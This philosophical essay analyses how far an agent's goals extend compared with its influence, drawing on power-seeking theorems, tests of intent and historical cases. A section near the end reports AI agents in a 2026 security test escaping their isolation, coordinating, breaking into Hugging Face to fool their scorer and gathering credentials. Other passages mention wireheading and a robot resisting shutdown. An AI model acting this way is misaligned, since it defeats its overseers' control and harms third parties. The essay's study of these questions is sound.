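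Some goals have no limit in extent but give most of their weight to a limited part of the world or its future. Suppose an agent cares about every future year, but gives each year 3 per cent less weight than the year before. About 95 per cent of the total weight then falls in the first 98 years. For goals like this, giving the extent that holds most of the weight is more informative than calling the scale infinite.

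Adam Shimi proposed a similar measure in *Locality of goals* (2020), based on the smallest ball centred on the system that one would need to look inside to evaluate the goal. The smaller the ball, the more *local* the goal. Getting one's own sensor to read 23 is about as local as a goal can be, keeping a room at 23 °C is a little less local, and ending cancer deaths worldwide is much less local.

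One of Shimi's readers objected that this measure gives the same value to caring about a whole galaxy and caring about a single vase on the far side of it. Levin's diagram has the same problem. It is also centred on the agent, so a goal can need a bigger shape because it is larger or because it is further away. It is better to report the distance separately, so that the vase counts as a small goal that is far away.

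The goal of keeping a room warm has the same scale even if someone moves the room across a continent, because under the definition above it still depends on the temperature of one room. The same reader pointed out that the goal stops being local after such a move, but only its distance has changed.

The reader also noticed that a system can check most goals by consulting its own memory, but that making *certain* it had eaten an ice cream, and hadn't been fooled by a virtual-reality machine, could take an endless search. The region a system must check to find out whether it has succeeded can therefore be much smaller or much larger than the thing it wants.

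### A warm room for a century

If the goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees for a century, the target state is a few metres across and lasts a hundred years. The actions needed may extend much further, since somebody has to secure fuel, replace boilers, train successors and stop the city from demolishing the building. If the room were in a cave that stayed at 20 degrees by itself, nobody would have to do anything, but the goal would be just as large. The result may be smaller or larger than the goal, since the heating might fail after thirty years, or it might last the whole century and also warm the flat upstairs.

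With luck and regular repairs, an ordinary thermostat could also keep the room at 20 degrees for a century, but it responds only to the current temperature. This matters when keeping the room warm now would mean less warmth later. Suppose the boiler will soon fail for good unless someone turns it off for a day to repair it. A system whose goal is to keep the room warm for as many of the century's 876,600 hours as possible will give up 24 of them, while the thermostat will call for heat throughout the repair.

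Shimi makes a related distinction between short-term and short-sighted goals. Wanting an ice cream is a short-term goal because it disappears once satisfied. Wanting never to be more than four hours from an ice cream is a long-term goal because it never ends, but it is short-sighted because checking whether it is met at any moment means looking only four hours either way. He also imagines a series of robots. One just twitches, another wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second, another in the next two seconds, and so on up to one that wants to maximise its twitching over the whole future. They might all move the same way for a while, but only a robot that cares about later twitching has a reason to avoid wearing out its motor.

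This weakens Levin's claim that healthy cells have a time horizon of decades, which shrinks to a year or so in cancer. He gives healthy cells the longer horizon because they maintain a body for up to about 100 years. But cells that only ever repaired present damage could also keep a body going that long, just as the thermostat could keep the room warm. We can't tell how far ahead a system is aiming from how long it maintains something.

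His case for large goals in space is stronger. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes experiments on the kidney tubules of newts, where 8 to 10 cells normally make up a cross-section. When researchers gave the cells extra copies of their genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around itself, leaving a channel in the middle. The structure stayed the same even though the number of cells and the method of forming it changed, which suggests that the process is directed at something larger than a normal cell.

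### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

Shimi sorts goals by what they depend on, following Evan Hubinger. Most human goals depend on the environment. A goal can also depend on the system's inputs, as when a system has the sole goal of a high reading on its temperature sensor, or on its outputs, as with the robot that just twitches. Or it can depend on the system's internal state, as when a very depressed person wants only to feel good.

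The system that wants a high reading has a goal about its input, and that goal extends no further than the sensor. Warming the room would achieve it, but so would holding a match under the sensor. Researchers call this kind of shortcut *wireheading*, which means getting the desired signal without the state of the world that the signal normally indicates. The match would not help a system that wanted the room to be warm, but the two systems could behave identically for years if neither found one.

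A goal this small can still require action on a large scale. Suppose the sensor displays the average temperature of a whole city and the system can't tamper with it. The system would have to heat the city to get the reading it aims for. Its pursued reach would be as large as the city, even though its final goal would still be the size of a sensor.

A system can have goals about its environment even if it can check only its inputs, outputs and internal states. Shimi's critical reader doubts that such goals exist because of this limit, but the objection confuses evidence of success with success itself. The prisoner may learn about world affairs only from newspapers, but if he had to choose in advance between peace that he would never hear about and forged newspapers announcing it, he could still choose peace. His goal would then depend on what countries do to each other.

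### Promises about the far future

Suppose a village society promises to ring the church bell once, five hundred years from now. The goal is small because it involves only one bell for a few seconds, but it is so far in the future that Shimi's ball would have to be huge to contain it. The society's pursued reach is much larger than its final goal, because it must look after the bell, the money and the instructions for five centuries.

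A promise can also describe a much larger outcome than the one its maker wants. A mayor might promise to keep the city dry until the year 2500, and even build a sea wall that stands for three hundred years, because she wants to win Thursday's election. The promise and the wall's effects both span centuries, but if a convincing fake would have suited her equally well, her goal extends no further than the election.

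### Goals an agent could have and goals it has

Levin usually speaks of the largest goal a system *could* pursue. In the conversation with Vervaeke and colleagues, he says that someone with goals about world peace a hundred years after their own death is probably human. Many humans have no such goal, but a retired man who cares only about his roses has as large a cone as a campaigner for disarmament if both are capable of working for peace. The cone is a maximum over the goals an agent could take up, much as empowerment is a maximum over the ways it could act, so neither measures what the agent is actually doing.

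"Could" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the agent would take up the goal tomorrow if asked, or that it might do so after years of training or a change to its body. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, says that an agent has one shape on the diagram at any time, but that its genome or design allows for many. His example is a person who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys because at midnight they will care more about eating than about their long-term health. The person can care about their health at both times, but at midnight acts on a shorter-term goal.

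A single figure for the cone would hide differences even among an agent's possible goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* gives the example of a honey bee, which can navigate over a fairly large area but may have little grasp of the past or future. Its possible goals therefore cover a wide area but a short time. The paper also counts an agent's range of control, the variety of its methods, and the size and complexity of its goals as dimensions of the cone. Including control and methods may be useful for describing intelligence as a whole, but it puts influence back into a measure meant for goals.

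### Goals as an observer's hypotheses

Someone has to work out an agent's goals, whether we ask what it could pursue or what it does pursue. Levin told Vervaeke and colleagues that claims about an agent's goals are hypotheses made by an observer, who may be a scientist, a predator, a parasite or the agent itself. He doesn't think any of these observers has access to an objective, universal truth about those goals, but he thinks experiments can show that some hypotheses are better than others. An observer should propose what a system is trying to do and how good it is at doing it, then intervene to test the proposal.

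*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* judges hypotheses by how efficiently they help us predict and control a system. By that standard, we shouldn't say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains everything it does. But we can't predict from Newton's laws alone where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go. We also need a model of what the mouse wants and how it finds its way.

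Once an observer has stated a hypothesis precisely, the scale of the proposed goal is no longer a matter of opinion. For example, the goal is the size of a sensor if the hypothesis is "it wants a high reading", and the size of a room if the hypothesis is "it wants the room to be warm". The observer can then measure which hypothesis better predicts the system's behaviour, and by how much.

Observations sometimes can't determine the scale of a goal. If a thermostat has only ever worked in an ordinary room with an accurate sensor, a goal about the sensor's reading and a goal about the room's temperature would produce the same switching. An observer should then report that the thermostat's goal, if it has one, could be anything from the size of a sensor to the size of a room. The same observations give no reason to credit the thermostat with a goal about the whole building, even if its boiler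 heats every floor.

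## The argument from large influence to wide goals

When a system's behaviour doesn't show how large its goal is, we might try to infer this from its influence, reasoning that a system that could change the whole world probably has a goal on that scale. There are at least three arguments for this inference, and writing out their premises shows where each one needs support.

### Defining reach as influence

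The shortest argument relies on a definition:

1. An agent's reach is the extent of what it can affect.
2. The scale of an agent's goals is its reach.
3. Therefore, an agent that can affect a great deal has goals on a large scale.

Premise 1 is acceptable as a definition of "reach", and Levin's 2019 description of the boundary around an agent comes close to using the word this way. But premise 2 is then a claim about the world, and it is false of the engineer who could set off a volcano but only wants to get home for dinner. If we instead define reach as the scale of an agent's goals, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is false of the same engineer. The argument seems to work only because "reach" changes its meaning between the two premises.

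If we treat both premises as definitions, the conclusion means only that an agent that can affect a great deal can affect a great deal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar complaint about definitions of power. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then power is useful to everybody. But so is a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena, and nobody concludes from this that intelligent machines will dance it.

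### Explaining large, orderly effects

A better argument treats goals as an explanation of what we observe:

1. The system's effects are large and orderly.
2. The best explanation of large, orderly effects is that the system aims at outcomes of that size.
3. Therefore, the system probably aims at outcomes of that size.

Sometimes this is good reasoning. If the streets of a city form a perfect grid, somebody probably planned the city. But premise 2 leaves out other explanations that are often just as good. Commuters who each want to be at their desks by nine produce a citywide rush hour that starts at nearly the same minute every weekday, though none of them wants one. Copying can also produce order on a large scale, as when manufacturers put the chemist's compound into millions of identical refrigerators. And the order may come from somebody else's goal, as when a broadcast tower delivers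 the same programme to a million homes.

The street grid is evidence of a city-sized plan only to the extent that smaller goals would not have produced it. If every builder had matched the plot next door, a grid might have spread without any plan for the city. So premise 2 holds only after we have ruled out the smaller goals, and the size of the effects doesn't rule them out.

People may also find this argument too convincing when the effects are harmful. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment suffers.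 Other participants, chosen at random, read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

Most participants who read about the harm (82 per cent) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Most who read about the help (77 per cent) said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people, in which a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. In this version, 77 per cent said the harm was intentional, and 70 per cent said the help was not. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

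A review, *The Knobe Effect*, lists studies in which other researchers found the same asymmetry with a variety of stories and in different cultures and age groups. In *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021) organised 20 teams in 8 countries to repeat 40 studies, and about 70 per cent of the results were replicated. That figure covers the whole sample, so it supports Knobe's result less directly than the replications in the review do.

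Participants knew from the story what the chairman cared about, so they weren't guessing at a hidden aim. They were willing to call a harmful effect intentional even though he wasn't trying to produce it. The risk is that we hear he harmed the environment intentionally and conclude that harming it was his goal. Knobe warns that ordinary language doesn't conclusively settle what counts as intentional.

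The experiments show very little about size. The effect on the environment was equally large whether it was good or bad, so size can't explain why the answers differed. Size might still influence people's judgements, but to find out, researchers would have to vary the size of an effect while keeping it equally bad. This would be hard, since poisoning a lake is usually worse than poisoning a pond.

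### Reasoning backwards from power

The argument that matters most for AI is about power:

1. Agents with wide goals have reason to seek power.
2. This system has power, or seeks it.
3. Therefore, its goals are wide.

"Goals" here has to mean *final* goals, the outcomes an agent wants for their own sake. Pursued reach includes whatever an agent seeks as a means, so a system trying to gain control of the whole world would already have worldwide pursued reach. The open question is whether it wants that control for the sake of something equally large.

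Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Marathon runners buy running shoes, but most people who buy running shoes never run a marathon. The argument also needs the premise that agents with narrow goals seldom seek power, and there are reasons to doubt it. Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that turned the planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. A proof might fill only a few hundred pages, but every extra computer could make finding one a little more likely.

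Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether worries like Minsky's have a mathematical basis or come from imagining that machines are like people. They work with *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats.

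They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution 𝒟, and *V\*ᴿ*(*s*, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent could get starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over being there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

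Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to room A, where it must stay for good. The right door leads to a hallway where it can't stop, so it must go on to room B or room C and stay there. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER in room A is 1/2, the average of one such number. In the hallway its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two. If the hallway led to nine rooms, its POWER there would be 9/10.

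Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. Room A is the best in two of the six possible assignments, so going right is optimal in the other four. Turner and colleagues use "most" in roughly this sense. They take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. "Most" versions favour an option if at least as many favour it as favour the alternative.

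The proof requires a kind of symmetry. The more powerful branch must contain a copy of the other, so that swapping states matches everything the robot could do on the left with something it could do on the right. In the example, we can swap A with B. The result for forks like this one also requires that the agent optimises long-run average reward and that the two branches lead to separate sets of final destinations. These conditions often hold when an agent can be switched off, because being off is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

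Turner and colleagues point out many of the theorem's limits. It applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe everything. It also counts all the shuffled reward functions equally, though designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. And moving to a more powerful position isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, an agent can head for a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3, and with random rewards the less powerful state is the optimal choice two times out of three. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many non-optimal ways of making decisions.

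More important for our purposes, the theorem doesn't account for size, because states in a Markov decision process have none. Room A could be any size without changing the count. So the theorem gives no reason to think that agents with wide goals seek power more than agents with narrow ones do. If seeking power is useful for most goals of every size, we can infer little about a system's goal from the fact that it seeks power.

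"Seeking" power also has a technical meaning here. An action seeks power if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more of it. A robot that goes right because it likes room B seeks power in this sense, even if the option of room C played no part in its choice. If premise 2 uses the word in this sense, it doesn't even establish that the system wants power as a means.

### Replies from Gallow and Tarsney

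Some philosophers doubt that most goals favour power. Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which discussions often run together. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, since hoarding would delay the delivery. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one.

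Gallow also asks what an agent would do if we picked its desires at random, without favouring any outcome. The agent is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two, but in a series of choices it tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes are on offer, one each day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If the agent cares only about which prize it gets, there is a nine in ten chance that its favourite comes after the first day, so it will probably wait. The same reasoning favours a hallway with nine rooms over a single room.

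He agrees that this bias exists but denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. If an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and then face the same choice again, the bias favours Russian roulette. Most people would not call playing Russian roulette a way to gain power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He defines power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's range in every direction, as more money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1 unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. It will also accept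 a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. To adapt his example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it makes a good result certain, while the second gives at most an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, because a 1/4 chance is better than 1/9. The choice is therefore evidence of how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent, but not of how wide its goals are.

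Tarsney expects power to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of *absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. But even absolute power can be over something small. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza.

If Gallow is right that narrow goals often don't favour seeking power, then power-seeking is somewhat better evidence that an agent's goals are wide. But if Tarsney is right that nearly absolute power would tempt almost any agent, then an attempt to take over the world is weak evidence about the agent's final goal, perhaps weaker than less alarming kinds of power-seeking.

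### How strong the evidence is

Suppose we initially think that 10 per cent of systems of some kind have wide final goals. Out of 1,000 such systems, we would expect 100 to have wide goals and 900 to have narrow ones. We then learn that a particular system has gained a lot of influence. How likely we should now think it is to have wide goals depends on how often each kind of system gains that much influence.

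| Chance of gaining influence with wide goals | Chance of gaining influence with narrow goals | Influential systems with wide goals | Influential systems with narrow goals | Share with wide goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 | 630 | 10% |

In the first row, wide goals almost guarantee influence, but learning that an agent has large influence barely raises our estimate of the probability that its goals are wide, because narrow goals often lead to influence too. The estimate rises more in the second row, where narrow goals seldom lead to influence. In the last row, somebody else gives agents influence without regard to their goals, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

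The chances of gaining influence with wide goals and with narrow goals affect the result only through their ratio. For influence to raise the probability of wide goals from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, it would have to be 81 times as likely with wide goals as with narrow ones. If the chance with wide goals is 0.9, then only one in 90 systems with narrow goals could gain influence.

These ratios depend on how the influence came about. A three-year-old who inherits a throne has influence over a whole country, but this is no evidence of what the child wants. Likewise, a bank that connects a language model to its payment system has given the model influence. Influence that is given can still be evidence about goals if those who give it pay attention to goals. A charity might choose a director because she wants to end malaria everywhere. A cautious company might instead give broad access mainly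 to systems whose goals look narrow. If it gave influence to 60 per cent of systems with narrow goals and 30 per cent of those with wide ones, an influential system would have only about a 5 per cent chance of having wide goals.

An agent can also *stumble on* influence, as the chemist did. The chemist's influence over the atmosphere depended on how many people would buy refrigerators, and just as many would have bought them if the chemist had wanted to change the climate. Here too, the estimate should change little.

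Influence that an agent has sought is better evidence of wide goals, but people seek influence for small reasons as well. A homeowner might campaign for months to join the town's planning committee so that nobody can build next to his garden. What an agent gives up for influence is more informative. If the homeowner sold his house to pay for the campaign, we should look for another explanation, because he would no longer have a garden to protect. Small sacrifices are less informative, since on Tarsney's account any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would run a slight risk to expand its options in every direction.

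An agent may also gain influence without seeking it and later act to keep it. If a child who inherits a throne grows up and fights to keep it, the fight would be evidence of wide goals, even though the inheritance was not.

### Goals without the influence to match

An agent needs some influence over an outcome to pursue it effectively, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for their measure of goal-directedness. If nothing a person does can affect whether it rains, then rain on the day she wanted it is luck, however hard she tried. So if we know that a system is effectively pursuing an outcome, we can infer that it has influence over that outcome, but we can't infer from its influence that it is pursuing anything.

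Despite this connection, an agent's goals can extend beyond its influence, because agents can also pursue outcomes ineffectively, as the prisoner does. A vaccinator may work to eradicate a disease worldwide although she can reach only the villages in her district. Her effort isn't futile, because she may succeed together with thousands of others, but her goal is far larger than anything she could bring about alone.

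People sometimes pursue a goal because they are mistaken about their influence. A man might broadcast a daily radio appeal to every government on Earth to disarm, unaware that his aerial blew down last winter. He has no influence over those governments, but he is still working for disarmament. If he knew about the aerial, he would presumably repair it or give up, so his pursuit is limited by the influence he *thinks* he has.

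The opposite mistake is possible too. Turner and colleagues note that their definition gives a person buying a lottery ticket the power to win, because some ticket would win. The buyer doesn't know which ticket that is, so the researchers suggest measuring power by the best policy an agent knows about instead of the best one that exists. This would lower the figure for the lottery player, but it still wouldn't register the man with the broken aerial, whose best known policy achieves nothing.

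Inferring narrow goals from small influence is therefore as risky as inferring wide goals from large influence. An AI model in a sealed test environment may be able to change only a few files, but its goals could still concern the world outside.

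## Narrow goals with vast side effects

An action usually has many effects, and only some of them explain why the agent acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test for identifying these. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

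In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4, so burning the garage is worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If Bob were going to receive the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he would not burn it, so he intended to collect the insurance. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and Bob would still burn it. The loss of the car was therefore a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

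In another example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because the patient's certain death without surgery doesn't make withholding surgery as good as operating. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended the survival. If surgery works one time in ten and survival is worth 1, operating is worth 0.1. If we guarantee survival without surgery in only the cases where surgery would have worked, withholding it is also worth 0.1. The guarantee is limited to those cases because the robot can't have intended a recovery that would have happened whatever it did.

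The test also counts means as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by getting the beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. The robot could skip any step that was going to happen without its help, so it intends all of them, and all are within its pursued reach.

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else.

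### Why the set of outcomes must be minimal

People often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her, the donation costs 6 and being on the mailing list is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4. She would still donate, so no single benefit passes the test. If she were going to get any two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would no longer donate.

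So the test has to allow sets of outcomes. But a set containing two benefits and the newsletter would also make keeping the money worth 8, which seems to show that Alice intended to get the newsletter. Ward and colleagues avoid this by requiring the set to be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set taken from it would work. Each benefit belongs to a minimal pair, so Alice intended all three. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, because removing it never makes a difference.

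In symbols, a set of outcomes *Y* passes if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{Y_{\pi}}\big]$$

and no smaller set does. Here *π* is the policy the agent followed, *π̂* is one it could have followed instead, and *U* is its utility. The subscript means that we hold the outcomes in *Y* at the values they would have had under *π*, in the cases that the guarantee covers.

Without this requirement, every effect of every action would count as intended, and pursued reach would be as large as causal reach. If we guaranteed every effect of the chemist's choice, including the damage to the ozone layer, a different compound would be just as good, because everything the chemist cared about would turn out the same.

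An effect can also be welcome without being intended. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 1 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 7, but a guaranteed payout of 10 would still stop him. If the loss of the car were worth 5 to him, burning the garage would be worth 11 and the payout would no longer stop him, so he would intend to destroy the car as well.

### Foreseen harm in ethics and law

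According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm deliberately. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must be neither the aim nor a means to it, and the intended good must be important enough to justify the harm.

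The standard illustration involves two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory and expects the explosion to kill the people living next door. The other bombs the same number of people so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. If the victims were going to die anyway, the first pilot would still have a reason to bomb the factory, because it would still be making shells, but the second pilot would have no reason to bomb them.

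Jonathan Bennett raised a well-known difficulty for this distinction. The second pilot doesn't strictly need anyone to die, since it would be enough for the victims to *seem* dead until the war was over. Ward and colleagues' test handles this quite well. If the victims were going to die anyway, the enemy would see it and lose heart, so the deaths pass the test, even though the appearance of death passes too.

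Ward and colleagues explain that their test captures only *direct* intent, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. The law often also recognises *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow. A man who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it may not want to kill the passengers, but he indirectly intends their deaths. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find intent if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

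Courts have good reason to count a wider range of effects, because they are deciding whom to hold responsible. Ordinary speakers do something similar when they say that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But people can be at fault for effects they weren't pursuing. If Alice had parked on another street that night, Bob wouldn't have gone looking for her car. Her car is therefore outside his pursued reach, even if he owes her compensation.

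### Leaded petrol, refrigerants and oxygen

The chemist had a real counterpart in Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, who discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1928 he and his colleagues produced the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant, to replace gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison a household when a refrigerator leaked. He demonstrated its safety in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle.

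Both inventions affected most of humanity. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, mostly because of petrol. In 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, the United Nations Environment Programme said that ending its use would prevent over 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The main CFC refrigerant stays in the atmosphere for about a century. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover around 2066, nearly 140 years after Midgley's work on refrigerants.

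The two cases differ in what Midgley knew. He had suffered from lead poisoning himself, and in 1924 several workers who made the additive died of it. He responded by washing his hands in the additive in front of reporters. He may not have foreseen the scale of the harm, but he knew that lead was poisonous, so the harm to the public resembles the harm to Alice's car. In 1974, thirty years after Midgley died, Molina and Rowland became the first to show that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Like the death of Louis's uncle, this harm was no part of what the agent thought he was doing.

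Neither harm passes the test. Midgley would still have wanted to stop engines from knocking if lead had been going to spread through the world's cities anyway, and he would have had little reason to add lead if engines had run smoothly without it. But we should be careful not to make the goal too small. General Motors wanted to sell its products to as many people as it could, so its pursued reach included a very large market. Alcohol also reduced knocking, but the company could not control its sale with a patent. If alcohol had been just as profitable, the company might have been happy to use it, which suggests that it pursued profit as well as quiet engines. The market was worldwide, but that doesn't make the atmosphere part of anyone's goal.

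Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere far more than Midgley did. These microbes use light to split water, build sugars with the hydrogen's electrons, and release oxygen as waste. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air contained less than a thousandth of one per cent of the oxygen it has now. Oxygen now makes up 21 per cent of the air, although algae and plants have also contributed. Earth is trillions of times wider than a typical cyanobacterial cell, which is a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

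A cyanobacterium's goal, if it has one, is something like keeping itself fed and dividing. Oxygen in the air doesn't help with this, and a cell surrounded by oxygen still has to split water to get electrons. Unlike Midgley, a single cell had almost no influence over the outcome, because the atmosphere would have turned out the same without it. The effect came from an enormous number of cells doing the same thing for a very long time.

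### Building a niche and changing one

Biologists have argued about a similar distinction. In *niche construction*, organisms modify their surroundings and so alter the conditions under which they and their descendants evolve. In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), Richard Dawkins objects that the term covers two different things. A beaver's dam is an adaptation, because genes for building dams spread when the resulting lakes helped the beavers that carried them. Many other changes are by-products that did nothing to help the genes behind them spread. Dawkins would keep the word "construction" for changes like the dam and call the by-products "niche changing". By this standard, the effects of cyanobacteria on their surroundings count as niche changing.

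Niche-construction theorists think this leaves out too much. Laland and Sterelny (2006) point out that in standard theory, a dam matters only for how it affects the spread of the genes for building dams. But the lake behind it also changes which teeth, tails and feeding habits serve a beaver best, and it can outlast the beavers that made it. By-products can have consequences of this kind too. Oxygen was toxic to much of the life that existed when it began to accumulate, and it later made large, active animals possible.

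Both sides have a point, because they are interested in different questions. An account of how evolution unfolded has to include every change that altered selection, whatever produced it, while an account of what an organism's behaviour is *for* needs Dawkins's distinction. Anyone measuring an agent's reach must likewise choose between counting all its effects and counting only those its behaviour is for. But showing that a dam is an adaptation doesn't show that the beaver has the lake as its goal, since natural selection could have favoured a beaver that piles sticks wherever it hears running water.

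### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a recent case involving AI agents, much of the wide effect was deliberate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents taking the test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype it never intended to release.

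The apparent purpose of this large operation was small. Each agent had to obtain a piece of data by exploiting a particular flaw, and many of the tasks were impossible. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right data without exploiting the flaw. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face primarily to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how the data was obtained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

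Other accounts put more emphasis on the search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. In its August account, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, but adds that concern about the scorer kept many agents going long after they had the right data. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents already had the data and were confident that no legitimate solution existed.

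The finding is still not certain, and "seemed primarily" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It warns that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Activity on Hugging Face fell when the agents under study found nothing that would help them fool the scorer, as METR's conclusion would predict, but the drop could also have occurred because a large share of them stopped running at about the same time for unknown reasons.

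The agents' final goal was about as large whether they were looking for answers or studying the scorer, since both were ways of passing one test. A more serious complication is that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own chances, to get information for the others. OpenAI also reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Perhaps they still wanted these things only for the sake of the test. But an agent that kept collecting access after it stopped caring about the test would have a different goal, and possibly a much larger one.

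### One sum on a million computers

A more modest version of Minsky's agent might have finishing one sum as its only final goal. The sum would take a single computer a thousand years. If the work can be divided evenly, a million computers could finish it in just under nine hours, so the agent takes control of a million computers.

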